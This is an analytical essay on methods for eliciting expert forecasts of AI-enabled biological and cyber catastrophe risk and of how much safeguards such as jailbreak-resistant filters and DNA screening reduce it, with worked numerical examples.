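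Whether ranges are wide enough also depends on the confidence level requested. In an earlier experiment, people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals about right and their 50% intervals too wide. Organisers could therefore ask for 70% intervals and calculate the others from them. But the analyst's choice of distribution would then determine the estimates outside the interval, including those for the rare disasters that may account for most of the expected harm.

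Other methods avoid asking for a range. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) describes a method in which people see all the possible values, divided into intervals, and estimate the probability of each interval. This worked better than asking for a range. People who had used it also considered more possible values when they later gave ordinary 90% intervals, so a short exercise before the real questions might help a panel. In *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, people make a series of choices on a computer, which works out a range consistent with those choices. Across four experiments, this greatly reduced overconfidence and made best guesses more accurate. Either method would take longer than asking for four numbers per estimate, which is an obstacle when each expert has 50 estimates to make.

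### Calibration training

Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course with 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours, includes repeated tests with feedback, and teaches people to start with very wide ranges and imagine why their answer might be wrong. Before and after the course, the analysts gave 90% intervals for the populations of 20 cities. They also judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger and rated their confidence in each answer.

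Averaged over the two tests, the analysts' intervals contained the true population about 56% of the time. The analysts did much better on this task after the course than before. On the true-or-false questions, they were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Those who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general, without making them better at judging when they were likely to be right.

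A risk model probably needs wider ranges for estimates of damages or numbers of attackers, so a course that only widens ranges could still be useful. But it could make a well-calibrated expert's ranges too wide. The study also had no group that took both tests without the course. Most analysts took the second test within five days of finishing the course, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. SaferAI's experts also do calibration exercises, but these are simpler, and the panel's results do not show whether they made a difference.

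Familiarity with a subject may not improve a panellist's intervals. After the course, the analysts gave slightly narrower intervals for cities they knew better, and those intervals were slightly less likely to contain the true value. The correlations were small, but they are a reason to watch for intervals that are too narrow on the questions a panellist knows most about.

### Asking about the tails

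Murray and colleagues ask experts for their uncertainty about average damage, and acknowledge that rare catastrophes can make up much of that average. They think few people can account for this intuitively, and that modelling the extremes separately would probably be more accurate. Separate modelling would also give decision makers the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which they may find more useful than an average.

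An expert who gives a 90% interval of $1 million to $100 million for the damage from a single attack could also estimate the chances that the damage exceeds $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. Suppose the answers are 5%, 1% and 0.1%. Even if every attack above $100 million does only the minimum damage for its band, these attacks add 4% × $100 million + 0.9% × $1 billion + 0.1% × $10 billion, or $23 million, to the mean. A lognormal distribution fitted to the interval alone would put their contribution at only about $11 million, less than half as much.

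Direct evidence that people can estimate small probabilities well is hard to get. Checking whether events that experts call 1% likely happen 1% of the time would take hundreds of questions with known answers, and the panels in Cooke's collection have about 14 questions each. With methods that ask for probabilities across the whole range, people's 90% intervals contain the true value more often, which is encouraging but doesn't show that people can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

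Experts may find it easier to estimate the chance of large losses if they start from a cause. The ransomware panel had already discussed one, attacks that threaten patients. Organisers could ask how likely such attacks are to become common within a year and how much damage each would do, then add them to the model as a separate scenario. Experts can argue about whether hospitals would pay and how the police would respond, which gives them more to reason about than a question about the chance of losses above $1 billion. The estimate will still be too low if the worst attacks have a cause that nobody on the panel thought of.

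## Conditional forecasts of risk with and without safeguards

Researchers can ask experts directly for the probability of a catastrophe, rather than for estimates of every step of an attack. Experts first assume that AI has a certain ability, then assume the same ability plus a safeguard. These conditional forecasts are written P(catastrophe | ability) and P(catastrophe | ability and safeguard), where the vertical line means "given". If the two scenarios differ only in the safeguard, subtracting the second probability from the first gives the absolute risk reduction. Each expert has to provide only two numbers, but each number depends on a long chain of reasoning that nobody can inspect unless the expert writes it down.

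Researchers have used the same format for other risks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025). Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, given several hypothetical test results.

### The 2025 biorisk study

The best-known conditional forecasts about safeguards come from Williams and colleagues. They asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They collected the answers between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME.

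Respondents gave an unconditional forecast and forecasts conditional on each of 13 possible AI abilities. For one of these, they had to suppose that in the first quarter of 2026 AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

For the safeguard questions, respondents assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. They said how their forecasts would change if two measures were in place. The first combined a requirement that leading AI models be proprietary, so that nobody could download their files, with protection against jailbreaking. The second was a law in major economies requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

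| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with both measures in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers to the ability questions were similar. With both measures, the experts' forecasts also came back close to 0.3% in the scenario where AI enabled 10% of non-experts.

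The 0.3% differs from the baseline risk defined earlier because it includes the chance that AI helps attackers by 2028. An expert who gives 0.3% overall and 1.25% with the influenza ability can think that ability at most 24% likely, since 24% of 1.25% is 0.3%. If the expert thinks it 10% likely, the risk without it must be about 0.19%. The 0.4% with both measures would then be about twice the risk in a world where AI lacks the ability, rather than slightly above it. Most of the experts expected the abilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040, which was too late in at least one case, so for many of them the risk without the ability may be the more relevant comparison.

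The published chart of ability forecasts shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval measures how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, so it can be narrow even when the experts disagree widely. A later survey by Parry and colleagues gives an idea of the disagreement. The median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

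Righetti also asked for 90% intervals. The median reviewer put the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.1%, with an interval from 0.01% to 1%. If AI could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, the estimate rose to 0.6%, with an interval from 0.1% to 3.3%. The intervals overlap, but a reviewer could still be sure that AI increases the risk, because much of the uncertainty, such as uncertainty about how many people would want to attempt an attack, affects both forecasts.

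Williams and colleagues invited about 1,500 experts, but only 46 (3%) completed the survey. They suggest that warning people it would take 5 to 15 hours may have been one reason. A forum post, *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, argues that with so few participants the results should not change anyone's views much. People willing to spend ten hours on AI and epidemics are probably more worried about them than their colleagues are, which would raise the forecasts both with and without the safeguards. The effect on the difference between the two forecasts is less clear.

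### Two measures behind one figure

The 0.4% forecast is for AI safeguards and DNA screening together, so it is weak evidence of how well AI safeguards work on their own. Screening happens later, when the attacker orders materials, and can stop people who have never used AI. It can therefore bring the risk below what it would be without AI's help, which even a perfect filter on the AI cannot do.

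An expert who forecasts a 0.4% risk with both screening and AI safeguards in place could be assuming very different effects for the AI safeguards. Suppose the risk is 0.2% without AI and AI raises it to 1.25%. If screening stops 60% of all attacks, the AI safeguards have to remove only 24% of the risk that AI adds for the total to reach 0.4%. If screening stops just 20%, they have to remove 71%. Without screening, the AI safeguards would leave a risk of 1.0% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

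To separate the effects of the two measures, organisers need four forecasts at the same level of ability: with neither measure, with each one alone, and with both. The effect of each measure may still depend on whether the other is in place. In the first case, AI safeguards lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points if nobody screens orders, but by 0.1 points if companies already do. A developer deciding whether to add a filter needs the figure for the screening that will be in place.

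The AI measure has two parts. Keeping model files private prevents attackers from removing the safeguards on their own computers, and resistance to jailbreaking makes the safeguards harder to get around online. A company that already keeps its files private would want to know only how much resistance to jailbreaking adds.

### Evidence or intervention

An expert can understand "if the safeguard is in place" in two ways. One is to treat the safeguard as evidence about the world. Governments may have required it because someone nearly carried out an attack, in which case the danger is probably higher than the expert thought. The other is to imagine adding the safeguard to the world as it is, with nothing else changing except as a result. Only the second reading gives the safeguard's effect. Researchers in causal inference usually write the probability under this reading as P(catastrophe | do(safeguard)),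 where "do" means that someone sets the condition from outside.

The two readings lead to opposite conclusions in the following invented example. The world has a 20% chance of being dangerous, with many capable attackers, and an 80% chance of being fairly safe. The annual risk without the safeguard is 4% in the dangerous world and 0.4% in the safe one, and the safeguard halves it in both. Governments have an 80% chance of requiring the safeguard if the world is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe.

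Out of 100 such worlds, 20 are dangerous, and 16 of those have the safeguard. Of the 80 safe worlds, 16 also have it. So half of the worlds with the safeguard are dangerous, compared with 4 of the 68 without it.

| Reading | Risk without the safeguard | Risk with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the world | 0.61% | 1.10% |
| Intervention | 1.12% | 0.56% |

An expert who uses the first reading is reasoning correctly about probability, because worlds with the safeguard are riskier on average. But anyone who judged the safeguard by that comparison would reject a measure that halves the risk.

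The error can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. If major economies have all passed screening laws, an expert may infer that governments are cooperating well and would also detect an outbreak quickly. The forecast then falls partly because of better public health, but the whole drop is counted as an effect of the safeguard.

Williams and colleagues fixed the share of non-experts who can synthesise influenza, so experts had no reason to infer from the safeguards that AI is more capable. They could still infer something about attackers or governments. The ability conditions have a similar problem, because an AI that can troubleshoot virology experiments can probably do many other things, such as help develop vaccines.

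Some forecasters treat a safeguard as evidence of the danger it is meant to reduce. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular expert panel when the US, UK or EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable. Some who expected a late one thought voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary. Both lines of reasoning are sensible for that question, but the first would distort an estimate of how much withholding a model reduces risk.

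The same survey included forecasts conditional on the speed of AI progress. The median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. For cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031, the median forecasts were $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. The institute says that such questions only partially identify the added risk from rapid progress. That caution is right because a world with rapid progress may also have less regulation or fiercer competition between companies.

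A question about a safeguard can explicitly rule out the first reading: "Imagine two worlds that are identical until 1 January 2028, with the same AI models, attackers and laws on DNA synthesis. On that day, a lottery decides whether all AI companies switch on a certain filter. They do so in only one of the worlds. Include all later effects of the filter, such as attackers switching to other tools. What is the probability of the epidemic during 2028 in each world?"

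The lottery matters because its result gives experts no information about the danger. Some experts may still return to the first reading, so organisers could also ask how many capable attackers exist on 1 January in each world. An expert who gives two different numbers has treated the filter as evidence about the danger.

### Forecasts without a score

The filter will either exist in 2028 or not, so at least one of the two forecasts will be impossible to check against an outcome. Organisers therefore can't score the difference between them, which is what they want to know. The problem grows with the number of conditions. Four combinations of measures at two levels of ability require eight forecasts, and at most one of those conditions can come true. An expert who wants a good score has little reason to think hard about the other seven.

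Even the forecast whose condition comes true is hard to check, because the probabilities are so small. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, that will be almost no evidence about who was right. A risk of 0.4% a year means one epidemic every 250 years on average, and 0.3% means one every 333 years. At conventional error rates, a statistician would need roughly 25,000 years of records to tell these two apart, and more than 600 years to tell 0.4% from 1.25%.

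It is also doubtful that people can mentally distinguish such numbers. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* examines a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to human survival. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01% and the median biorisk expert put it at 1%. The gap widened during the tournament, as the superforecasters' estimate fell about tenfold and the experts' rose slightly, though only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. Asking for estimates in the form "1 in 250" instead of "0.4%" may help people notice when they are choosing between numbers that feel the same.

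### How good is the safeguard?

"Anti-jailbreaking measures" could mean a filter that an amateur can bypass in an afternoon or one that withstands a professional red team for weeks. If one expert assumes a bypass probability of 5% and another assumes 50%, their estimates of how much of the added risk remains will differ tenfold, even if they agree completely about the threat.

The other measures leave similar gaps. Requiring models to be proprietary doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. A screening law might cover every order or only long pieces of DNA, and Righetti notes that no screening solution exists for small fragments. Experts also have to judge whether companies would obey the law.

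The influenza condition is also ambiguous. If AI has "enabled" half of non-experts to make the virus, a forecaster could assume that the non-experts succeeded despite any safeguards, in which case jailbreaking protection would make no difference to the forecast. The question should specify that the 50% refers to an unprotected model. It should also include the number of hours a red team needs to get past the filter.

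### Questions with earlier answers

Researchers can work around the missing outcomes by asking about something that they will observe soon and that bears on the catastrophe. Parry and colleagues tried this with a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus, with or without AI models. They asked forecasters how likely an outbreak in 2028 would be, given different results from a repeat of the trial in 2026. If 25% of the novices with AI succeeded and 5% of those without, the median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

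The forecasters also learned the result of the original trial, in which AI had helped much less than most of them expected. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak in response, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The 15 people who had best predicted the trial still disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak. In the first survey, their median forecast was 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. A forecaster who correctly predicts what novices achieve in a laboratory can still misjudge how many of them would ever want to release a virus.

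To test safeguards, a trial like this could add a third group that uses the AI with its safeguards switched on. The researchers had removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models for the original trial, so versions with safeguards presumably existed. Forecasters could predict the success rate with and without safeguards, and organisers could score both forecasts because both conditions would occur. Random assignment would also make it clear that the forecasts are about the effect of the safeguards, not about what their presence suggests about other conditions.

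A conditional tree links several short-term questions to the final one. The first question might be whether a red team gets past a filter within 40 hours, and the second whether police catch anyone using the model to plan an attack. The forecaster gives a probability for each branch and a risk of catastrophe at the end of each path. As the answers become known, the forecaster follows the matching path to update the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute experimented with trees for AI risk between May 2022 and October 2023, and analysed the questions by their value of information, which is how much a forecast can be expected to improve or change once the answer is known.

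Suppose a forecaster puts the annual risk at 1.0% if the red team succeeds and 0.4% if it fails. If the red team has a 30% chance of success, the overall risk is 0.58%, and learning the result changes the forecast by 0.25 percentage points on average. If the chance is 2%, the average change is only about 0.02 points, because the result will almost certainly be the one the forecaster expected. The repeat of the laboratory trial has the same weakness, because Parry and colleagues' respondents would have reacted strongly to a success rate of 25% with AI, but their median prediction for 2026 was 7%.

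The aim of a tree is to learn what kind of world we are in, so it is correct to treat each answer as evidence. This makes a tree a poor guide to whether to adopt a safeguard. For the question "Do governments require filters by 2027?", the "yes" branch may well have a higher risk than the "no" branch, as in the earlier example.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward forecasters without using the actual outcome. Organisers split skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median answer. If everyone expects the other group to reason carefully, the best strategy is to do the same. The method works equally well for conditions that never come true, so organisers can reward effort on forecasts both with and without a safeguard.

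However, the method rewards agreement with the other group. A forecaster with good private evidence that a filter is useless would score worse by saying so if the other group has not seen that evidence. Published figures make this problem worse, because anyone who knows that an earlier panel said 0.4% can use that figure as an easy guess for the next panel's answer. The method therefore seems better at getting people to think carefully than at revealing what only one of them knows.

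Organisers also have to distinguish a prediction about other people's opinions from the probability of an outcome. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that an earlier survey of the institute's panel had confused the two. Panellists were asked what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and the institute's report presented their answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But someone could answer 20% for "rapid" because they saw a one-in-five chance that the whole panel would choose it, or because they were certain that a fifth of the panel would. The institute later changed the wording.

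## Asking for a risk reduction directly or subtracting two risks

Once researchers have forecasts with and without a safeguard, they still have to choose how to measure its effect. In the biorisk survey by Williams and colleagues, the experts' median forecasts were 0.3% overall, 1.25% with the influenza ability, and 0.4% with AI safeguards and DNA screening added. These numbers give three measures of effectiveness:

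| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk reduction | 1.25% − 0.4% | 0.85 percentage points |
| Relative risk reduction | 0.85 / 1.25 | 68% |
| Share of AI-added risk removed | 0.85 / (1.25 − 0.3) | 89% |

A government comparing these measures with other ways to save lives needs the absolute reduction. The epidemics in the survey each kill more than 100,000 people, so a reduction of 0.85 percentage points prevents at least 850 expected deaths a year. The relative reduction doesn't give a number of deaths, but it stays the same if an expert has overestimated both risks tenfold.

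The 89% is the least certain of the three results because it assumes the risk without AI's help is 0.3%. If that risk is instead 0.19%, as it was for the expert in the previous section who thought the influenza ability was only 10% likely, the share removed falls to 80%. The other two results don't change.

### Subtracting medians

All three results come from panel medians, and the difference between two medians can be far from the median expert's own view of the difference. In this invented panel, the medians are the same as in the survey:

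| Expert | Risk without the measures | Risk with them | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45% | 0.40% | 0.05 points | 11% |
| B | 1.25% | 1.15% | 0.10 points | 8% |
| C | 3.00% | 0.10% | 2.90 points | 97% |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.40% | 0.10 points | 11% |

Subtracting the medians gives a reduction of 0.85 points, although two of the three experts think the measures do very little. The median risk without the measures comes from expert B and the median risk with them from expert A, so the subtraction compares estimates from two different people. Organisers can avoid this by calculating each expert's reduction before taking the median. Means don't have this problem for absolute reductions, because the difference between two means equals the mean of the individual differences. In this example, however, the mean reduction of about 1 point comes almost entirely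 from expert C.

### Treating the two risks as independent

A different error arises when modellers subtract risks that are both very uncertain. Suppose an expert puts the annual risk at 1% without a safeguard and 0.4% with it, and thinks each figure could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction. The 90% intervals are 0.1% to 10% and 0.04% to 4%. A modeller represents both risks with lognormal distributions and samples from each independently.

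The logarithm of each risk has a standard deviation of ln(10) / 1.645, or 1.40. The difference between the two logarithms has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.40, or 1.98. If Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, then:

P(safeguard appears to raise the risk) = Φ(−ln(1 / 0.4) / 1.98) = Φ(−0.46) ≈ 32%

The expert probably doesn't believe this. Much of the uncertainty is about how many people want to start an epidemic and how far a virus would spread, which the safeguard doesn't affect. When the computer draws the two risks independently, it often compares a world with few attackers and no safeguard to a world with many attackers and a safeguard.

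The modeller could instead ask for the risk without the safeguard and the fraction of it that would remain. Suppose the expert again says 1%, within a factor of 10, and thinks 40% of the risk would remain, with a 90% interval from 20% to 80%. Multiplying the two puts the risk with the safeguard at 0.4%, uncertain by a factor of about 11. Each risk estimate is almost the same as before, but the safeguard now raises the risk in only 1.5% of draws. The uncertainty about attackers and viruses cancels because it affects both risks equally.

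The average absolute reduction hardly changes, from about 1.6 points with independent draws to 1.5 points with the ratio. Someone who only wants the expected harm prevented can therefore subtract the two means. But treating the risks as independent distorts the interval around that figure and the apparent chance that the safeguard works at all.

### How medical researchers ask

Medical researchers face the same choice when they ask experts about a treatment before its trial has finished. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* describes a trial of pyrimethamine for preventing the infection toxoplasmosis in people with HIV. Five experts first estimated the chance of infection or death within two years on a placebo. They then drew a distribution for the same chance on the drug, assuming their placebo estimate was correct. The researchers used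 these answers to calculate a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly harm occurs in the two groups. For rare events, the hazard ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two risks.

This procedure keeps the questions concrete because each expert estimates the chance of an outcome that doctors could observe. It also avoids counting uncertainty about the placebo group twice. However, *What Do You Think?* warns that experts may anchor on the first quantity they give and understate the differences between groups. An expert who has just said 1% may stay too close to that figure when estimating the risk with a safeguard.

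Other researchers ask about the difference directly. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) recommends choosing between absolute and relative differences by asking the experts which depends less on the result in the control group. For a filter on an AI model, the measure that depends least on the risk without the filter is probably the share of AI-added risk removed. In the earlier example, a filter with a 20% bypass probability removed 80% of the $60 million that AI added, and 60% of the total. If AI had added only $20 million, the filter would still have removed 80% of that, but only 40% of the total. DNA screening also stops attackers who never use AI, so its relative reduction in total risk may be more stable.

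*Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) suggests that clinicians may find differences in probability easier to give than odds ratios, but also reports that some experts prefer hazard ratios. A doctor can easily picture 55 patients in 100 recovering instead of 40, but few people could picture the difference between annual risks of 1% and 0.4%, which is an argument for using ratios when the harm is rare.

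The people who know the baseline may also be different from those who know the effect. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for trials in rare diseases, advises asking about the treatment effect only if the experts have experience with both treatments, and otherwise asking about the control group alone. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*, SaferAI similarly has one expert review a baseline and others estimate what AI adds. For safeguards, crime specialists could estimate the baseline and safeguard engineers could estimate the ratio.

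### The price of a ratio

A ratio alone is not enough to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost, because experts can agree on the ratio and still disagree widely about the underlying risk. A 60% reduction prevents an average of six epidemics every thousand years if the annual risk is 1%, but six every million years if the annual risk is 0.001%.

Asking for a ratio can also anchor experts' answers. *Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial* describes a study of pharmacists' efforts to reduce medication errors, in which researchers gave experts the baseline error rate and asked for the relative reduction. But they first told the experts that the trial's design assumed reductions of 10% in the control group and 50% in the intervention group. An expert with no firm opinion could easily have settled near those figures. A developer who mentions a safety target before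 asking how much a filter reduces risk would create the same problem.

The same researchers opened with a better question, which was whether the expert expected errors to rise or fall, and used the answers to check the later numbers for consistency. Some AI safeguards could plausibly increase risk, for instance by keeping a useful tool from defenders, so allowing only answers between a 0% and 100% reduction would exclude a view that some experts hold.

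A ratio may also depend on who attacks. *Assurance Methods for designing a clinical trial with a delayed treatment effect* (2023) uses the standard assumption that the hazard ratio is independent of how the control group fares. That assumption fails for AI safeguards if amateurs and state hackers respond differently to a filter and nobody knows which group causes most of the risk.

### The worm model

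Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents for the parts of a risk model, the total risk, and the relative effect of two safeguard policies. They estimate that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion of damage and the NotPetya worm about $10 billion. Both worms used tools leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti call these tools elite exploits, meaning code that takes control of a machine without its user doing anything and works on more than 10 million systems.

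In their AI scenario, a study finds that access to leading models lets a quarter of individual professional hackers develop such exploits with three months of full-time work. By default, anyone can download the models, which have no safeguards. For each of five classes of attackers, the model multiplies capability, the chance that they could build a worm within a year, by willingness, the chance that at least one of them would release it. If p is that product for each class, then:

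Expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

The part in square brackets is the chance of at least one attack. Halstead and Righetti count only the first major worm, because that worm might lead to better defences or inspire imitators. They calculate what AI adds by subtracting the expected damage without the AI ability from the expected damage with it.

In the survey's first wave, respondents estimated capability and willingness, the total risk, and the effect of the policies. In the second, they estimated only capability and willingness, over 12 months instead of three. These are the second wave's medians without further AI progress, in the order authors / experts / superforecasters:

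| Attackers | Willing to release a worm | Able to develop an elite exploit | Able to do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
| Individual professionals | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| Teams of 10 | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| State teams of 100 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
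| State teams of 1,000 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

Multiplying these medians gives a rough annual chance of attack of 4% for the authors, 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. Since 2009, two such worms have each caused at least $1 billion of damage, a rate of about 13% a year. The experts' figure mostly reflects attacks by the most capable states, while the superforecasters' mainly reflects attacks by criminal teams and mid-level states. The expert medians are based on only four people.

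Halstead and Righetti set the damage at $1 billion to $150 billion and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. They found that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage. The 90% intervals within each group span a factor of 10 to 100, though the groups usually differ from each other by less than a factor of 10.

The model treats everyone in a class as equally capable, which could understate the risk. If each of 10,000 professional hackers had an independent 0.1% chance of being able to build a worm, about ten of them could do it, but the model gives the whole class a 0.1% chance. Halstead and Righetti now think a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

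### Direct estimates of the same risk

When respondents estimated the total risk directly, the AI ability raised it about three to five times:

| Estimate for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, with the AI ability | 41% (3.5 times the baseline) | 15% (3 times the baseline) |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
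| Expected damage from all such worms, with the AI ability | $67 billion (4.5 times the baseline) | $33 billion (3.3 times the baseline) |

The increases imply baseline chances of about 12% and 5% for a $10 billion attack. Halstead and Righetti combined the baseline forecasts with damage of $10 billion to $100 billion per attack. This gave a median annual loss of $2.4 billion for the experts and $990 million for the superforecasters, broadly in line with a historical average of around $1 billion.

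The directly estimated annual damages are about ten times higher than that average, and Halstead and Righetti find them implausible. Respondents gave a probability for each range of damage. The researchers multiplied each probability by the damage in that range and added up the results, and respondents could then correct the total. Smaller worms are unlikely to explain the gap, since a few very large attacks should account for most of the damage.

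Tiny probabilities may explain part of it. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, although the paper's upper bound for one attack is $150 billion. That answer alone adds between $0.95 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected damage. An expert who writes 0.1% to mean "almost impossible" can double the expected damage without noticing.

The model also gives higher chances than the direct question. If the damage range is treated as a lognormal 90% interval, about 55% of attacks would cause at least $10 billion of damage. The second-wave medians then imply a baseline chance of about 21% for the experts and 14% for the superforecasters, compared with 12% and 5% when asked directly. Respondents may think of more routes when they consider five kinds of attackers one at a time. But the direct answers came from the first wave, which had twice as many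 experts, so the difference may not be due to the format.

Halstead and Righetti see advantages in both approaches. A direct question takes less time and lets experts account for causes that the model leaves out. A model shows where people disagree (here, about whether criminal teams would release a worm) and which further evidence would help. Halstead and Righetti put less weight on the direct estimates of annual damages than on their other estimates, which seems right given how far the direct estimates are from the historical record.

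The increases range from 3 to 4.5 times and vary much less than the baselines, which suggests that experts can agree on a ratio while disagreeing on the level of risk. However, the same people answered both direct questions and may have applied a similar multiplier each time, which weakens this evidence.

### Two release policies

For the safeguard questions, respondents gave the risk of a $10 billion attack relative to unrestricted open release. Under one policy, companies kept the models proprietary and trained them to refuse harmful requests. Five red-teamers couldn't find a universal jailbreak in a week, but ten could within two months. The companies aimed to fix any new jailbreak within two weeks, and their security would stop most individual hackers from stealing the model. This description is far more specific than the "anti-jailbreaking measures" in the biorisk survey.

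The other policy gave defenders a head start. Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted bug hunters would get the unrestricted model for four months while the public used a version with safeguards. After that, anyone could download the unrestricted model. The early-access stage resembles Anthropic's initial release of its Mythos model in 2026, which was limited to about 150 vetted organisations.

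The median expert and the median superforecaster thought each policy would lower the risk compared with open release. Respondents disagreed strongly about how much, and some expected only a small effect. Many thought proprietary release would mainly stop less skilled hackers. They worried that sophisticated groups would steal a model, remove its protections and sell exploits to others. Monitoring could reveal suspicious use, but some doubted companies could tell attackers from legitimate security researchers.

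Part of this disagreement may be about the attackers. Suppose two respondents agree that the safeguards stop 80% of attacks by individuals and 10% of attacks by states. A respondent who thinks individuals cause three quarters of the risk would estimate an overall reduction of 63%, while one who thinks they cause a quarter would estimate 28%. Asking for a separate ratio for each type of attacker would show whether respondents disagree about the safeguards or about who is likely to attack.

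Several respondents thought four months was too short for defenders, who have a huge amount of software to check and must decide which flaws to fix first. Users also have to install the fixes, which Halstead and Righetti think takes two weeks to three months for 90% of users of popular software. Others objected that the eventual open release cancels much of the benefit. If early access prevented every attack for four months but had no later effect, it would cut a constant annual risk by a third. The reduction would be larger only if the fixes kept protecting users after attackers got the same model.

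## Dependence between parameters

Halstead and Righetti's worm model multiplies the chance that attackers could build a worm by the chance that they would release it. The product is correct only if the second chance is estimated for attackers who can build one. Most risk models multiply more factors in this way, so dependence between the factors matters a good deal.

Events in an attack can depend on each other. Someone who passes one step is more likely to pass the next, because the same skills help with both, and this dependence changes the risk estimate itself. Uncertain parameters can also depend on each other. If AI helps attackers more than experts thought, more people will probably try, so an expert who underestimates how much AI helps is likely to have underestimated the number of attackers too. This kind of dependence mainly changes how far off the risk estimate could be, though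 it can also raise the mean.

### Skilled attackers and the average

Suppose 1,000 people want an AI model's help with an attack that none of them could carry out alone. Skilled attackers are better than novices both at getting past the developer's filter and at using the model's help.

| Attackers | Number | Get past the filter | Succeed if they have the AI's help | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
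| Skilled | 200 | 60% | 20% | 24 |
| Novices | 800 | 10% | 2.5% | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 6% | 26 |

A modeller who has only the two averages would calculate 1,000 × 20% × 6%, or 12 successful attacks, which is less than half the true number of about 26. Without the filter there would be 60, so the filter prevents 57% of them, not the 80% calculated from the averages.

The difference is the covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities vary together across attackers:

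average of (bypass × success) = average bypass × average success + covariance

Here, 2.6% = 1.2% + 1.4%. The modeller can avoid the error by asking how often attackers succeed *among those who get past the filter*. That rate is 26 out of 200, or 13%, and 20% × 13% gives the correct 2.6%.

The error can go the other way if skilled attackers hardly need AI. Suppose they would succeed 19% of the time without it, and novices never would. AI then adds 22 successful attacks without a filter (2 by skilled attackers and 20 by novices) and 3.2 with one. The filter removes 85% of the risk that AI adds, slightly more than the 80% that the average bypass probability implies. To judge a safeguard, the modeller needs to know whether the people who get past it are those who gain most from AI, who may not be those most likely to succeed.

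Dependence also matters when a developer combines safeguards. Suppose 10% of attackers can get around a model's refusals and 10% can get around a separate filter. Then 1% can get around both if the two abilities are independent, but 10% can if the same attackers have both. Similarly, the earlier example in which an attacker's chance of success rises from 20% to 89% over ten tries assumes that the tries are independent. If a fifth of attackers know a trick that always works and the rest never get through, the chance is still 20% after ten tries.

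### Errors that move together

Suppose a risk estimate is the product of five factors, each with a lognormal distribution and a 90% interval from one third to three times its median. If the factors are independent, some will probably be too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. If they are fully correlated, all five are too high or too low together.

On a logarithmic scale the factors add up, and the variance of their sum includes a term for every pair. If each pair has the same correlation ρ, the product is uncertain by a factor of:

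3^√(5 + 20ρ)

| Correlation between the logarithms | Product uncertain by a factor of | Mean relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 38 | 12 times |
| 0.5 | 70 | 28 times |
| 1 | 243 | 264 times |

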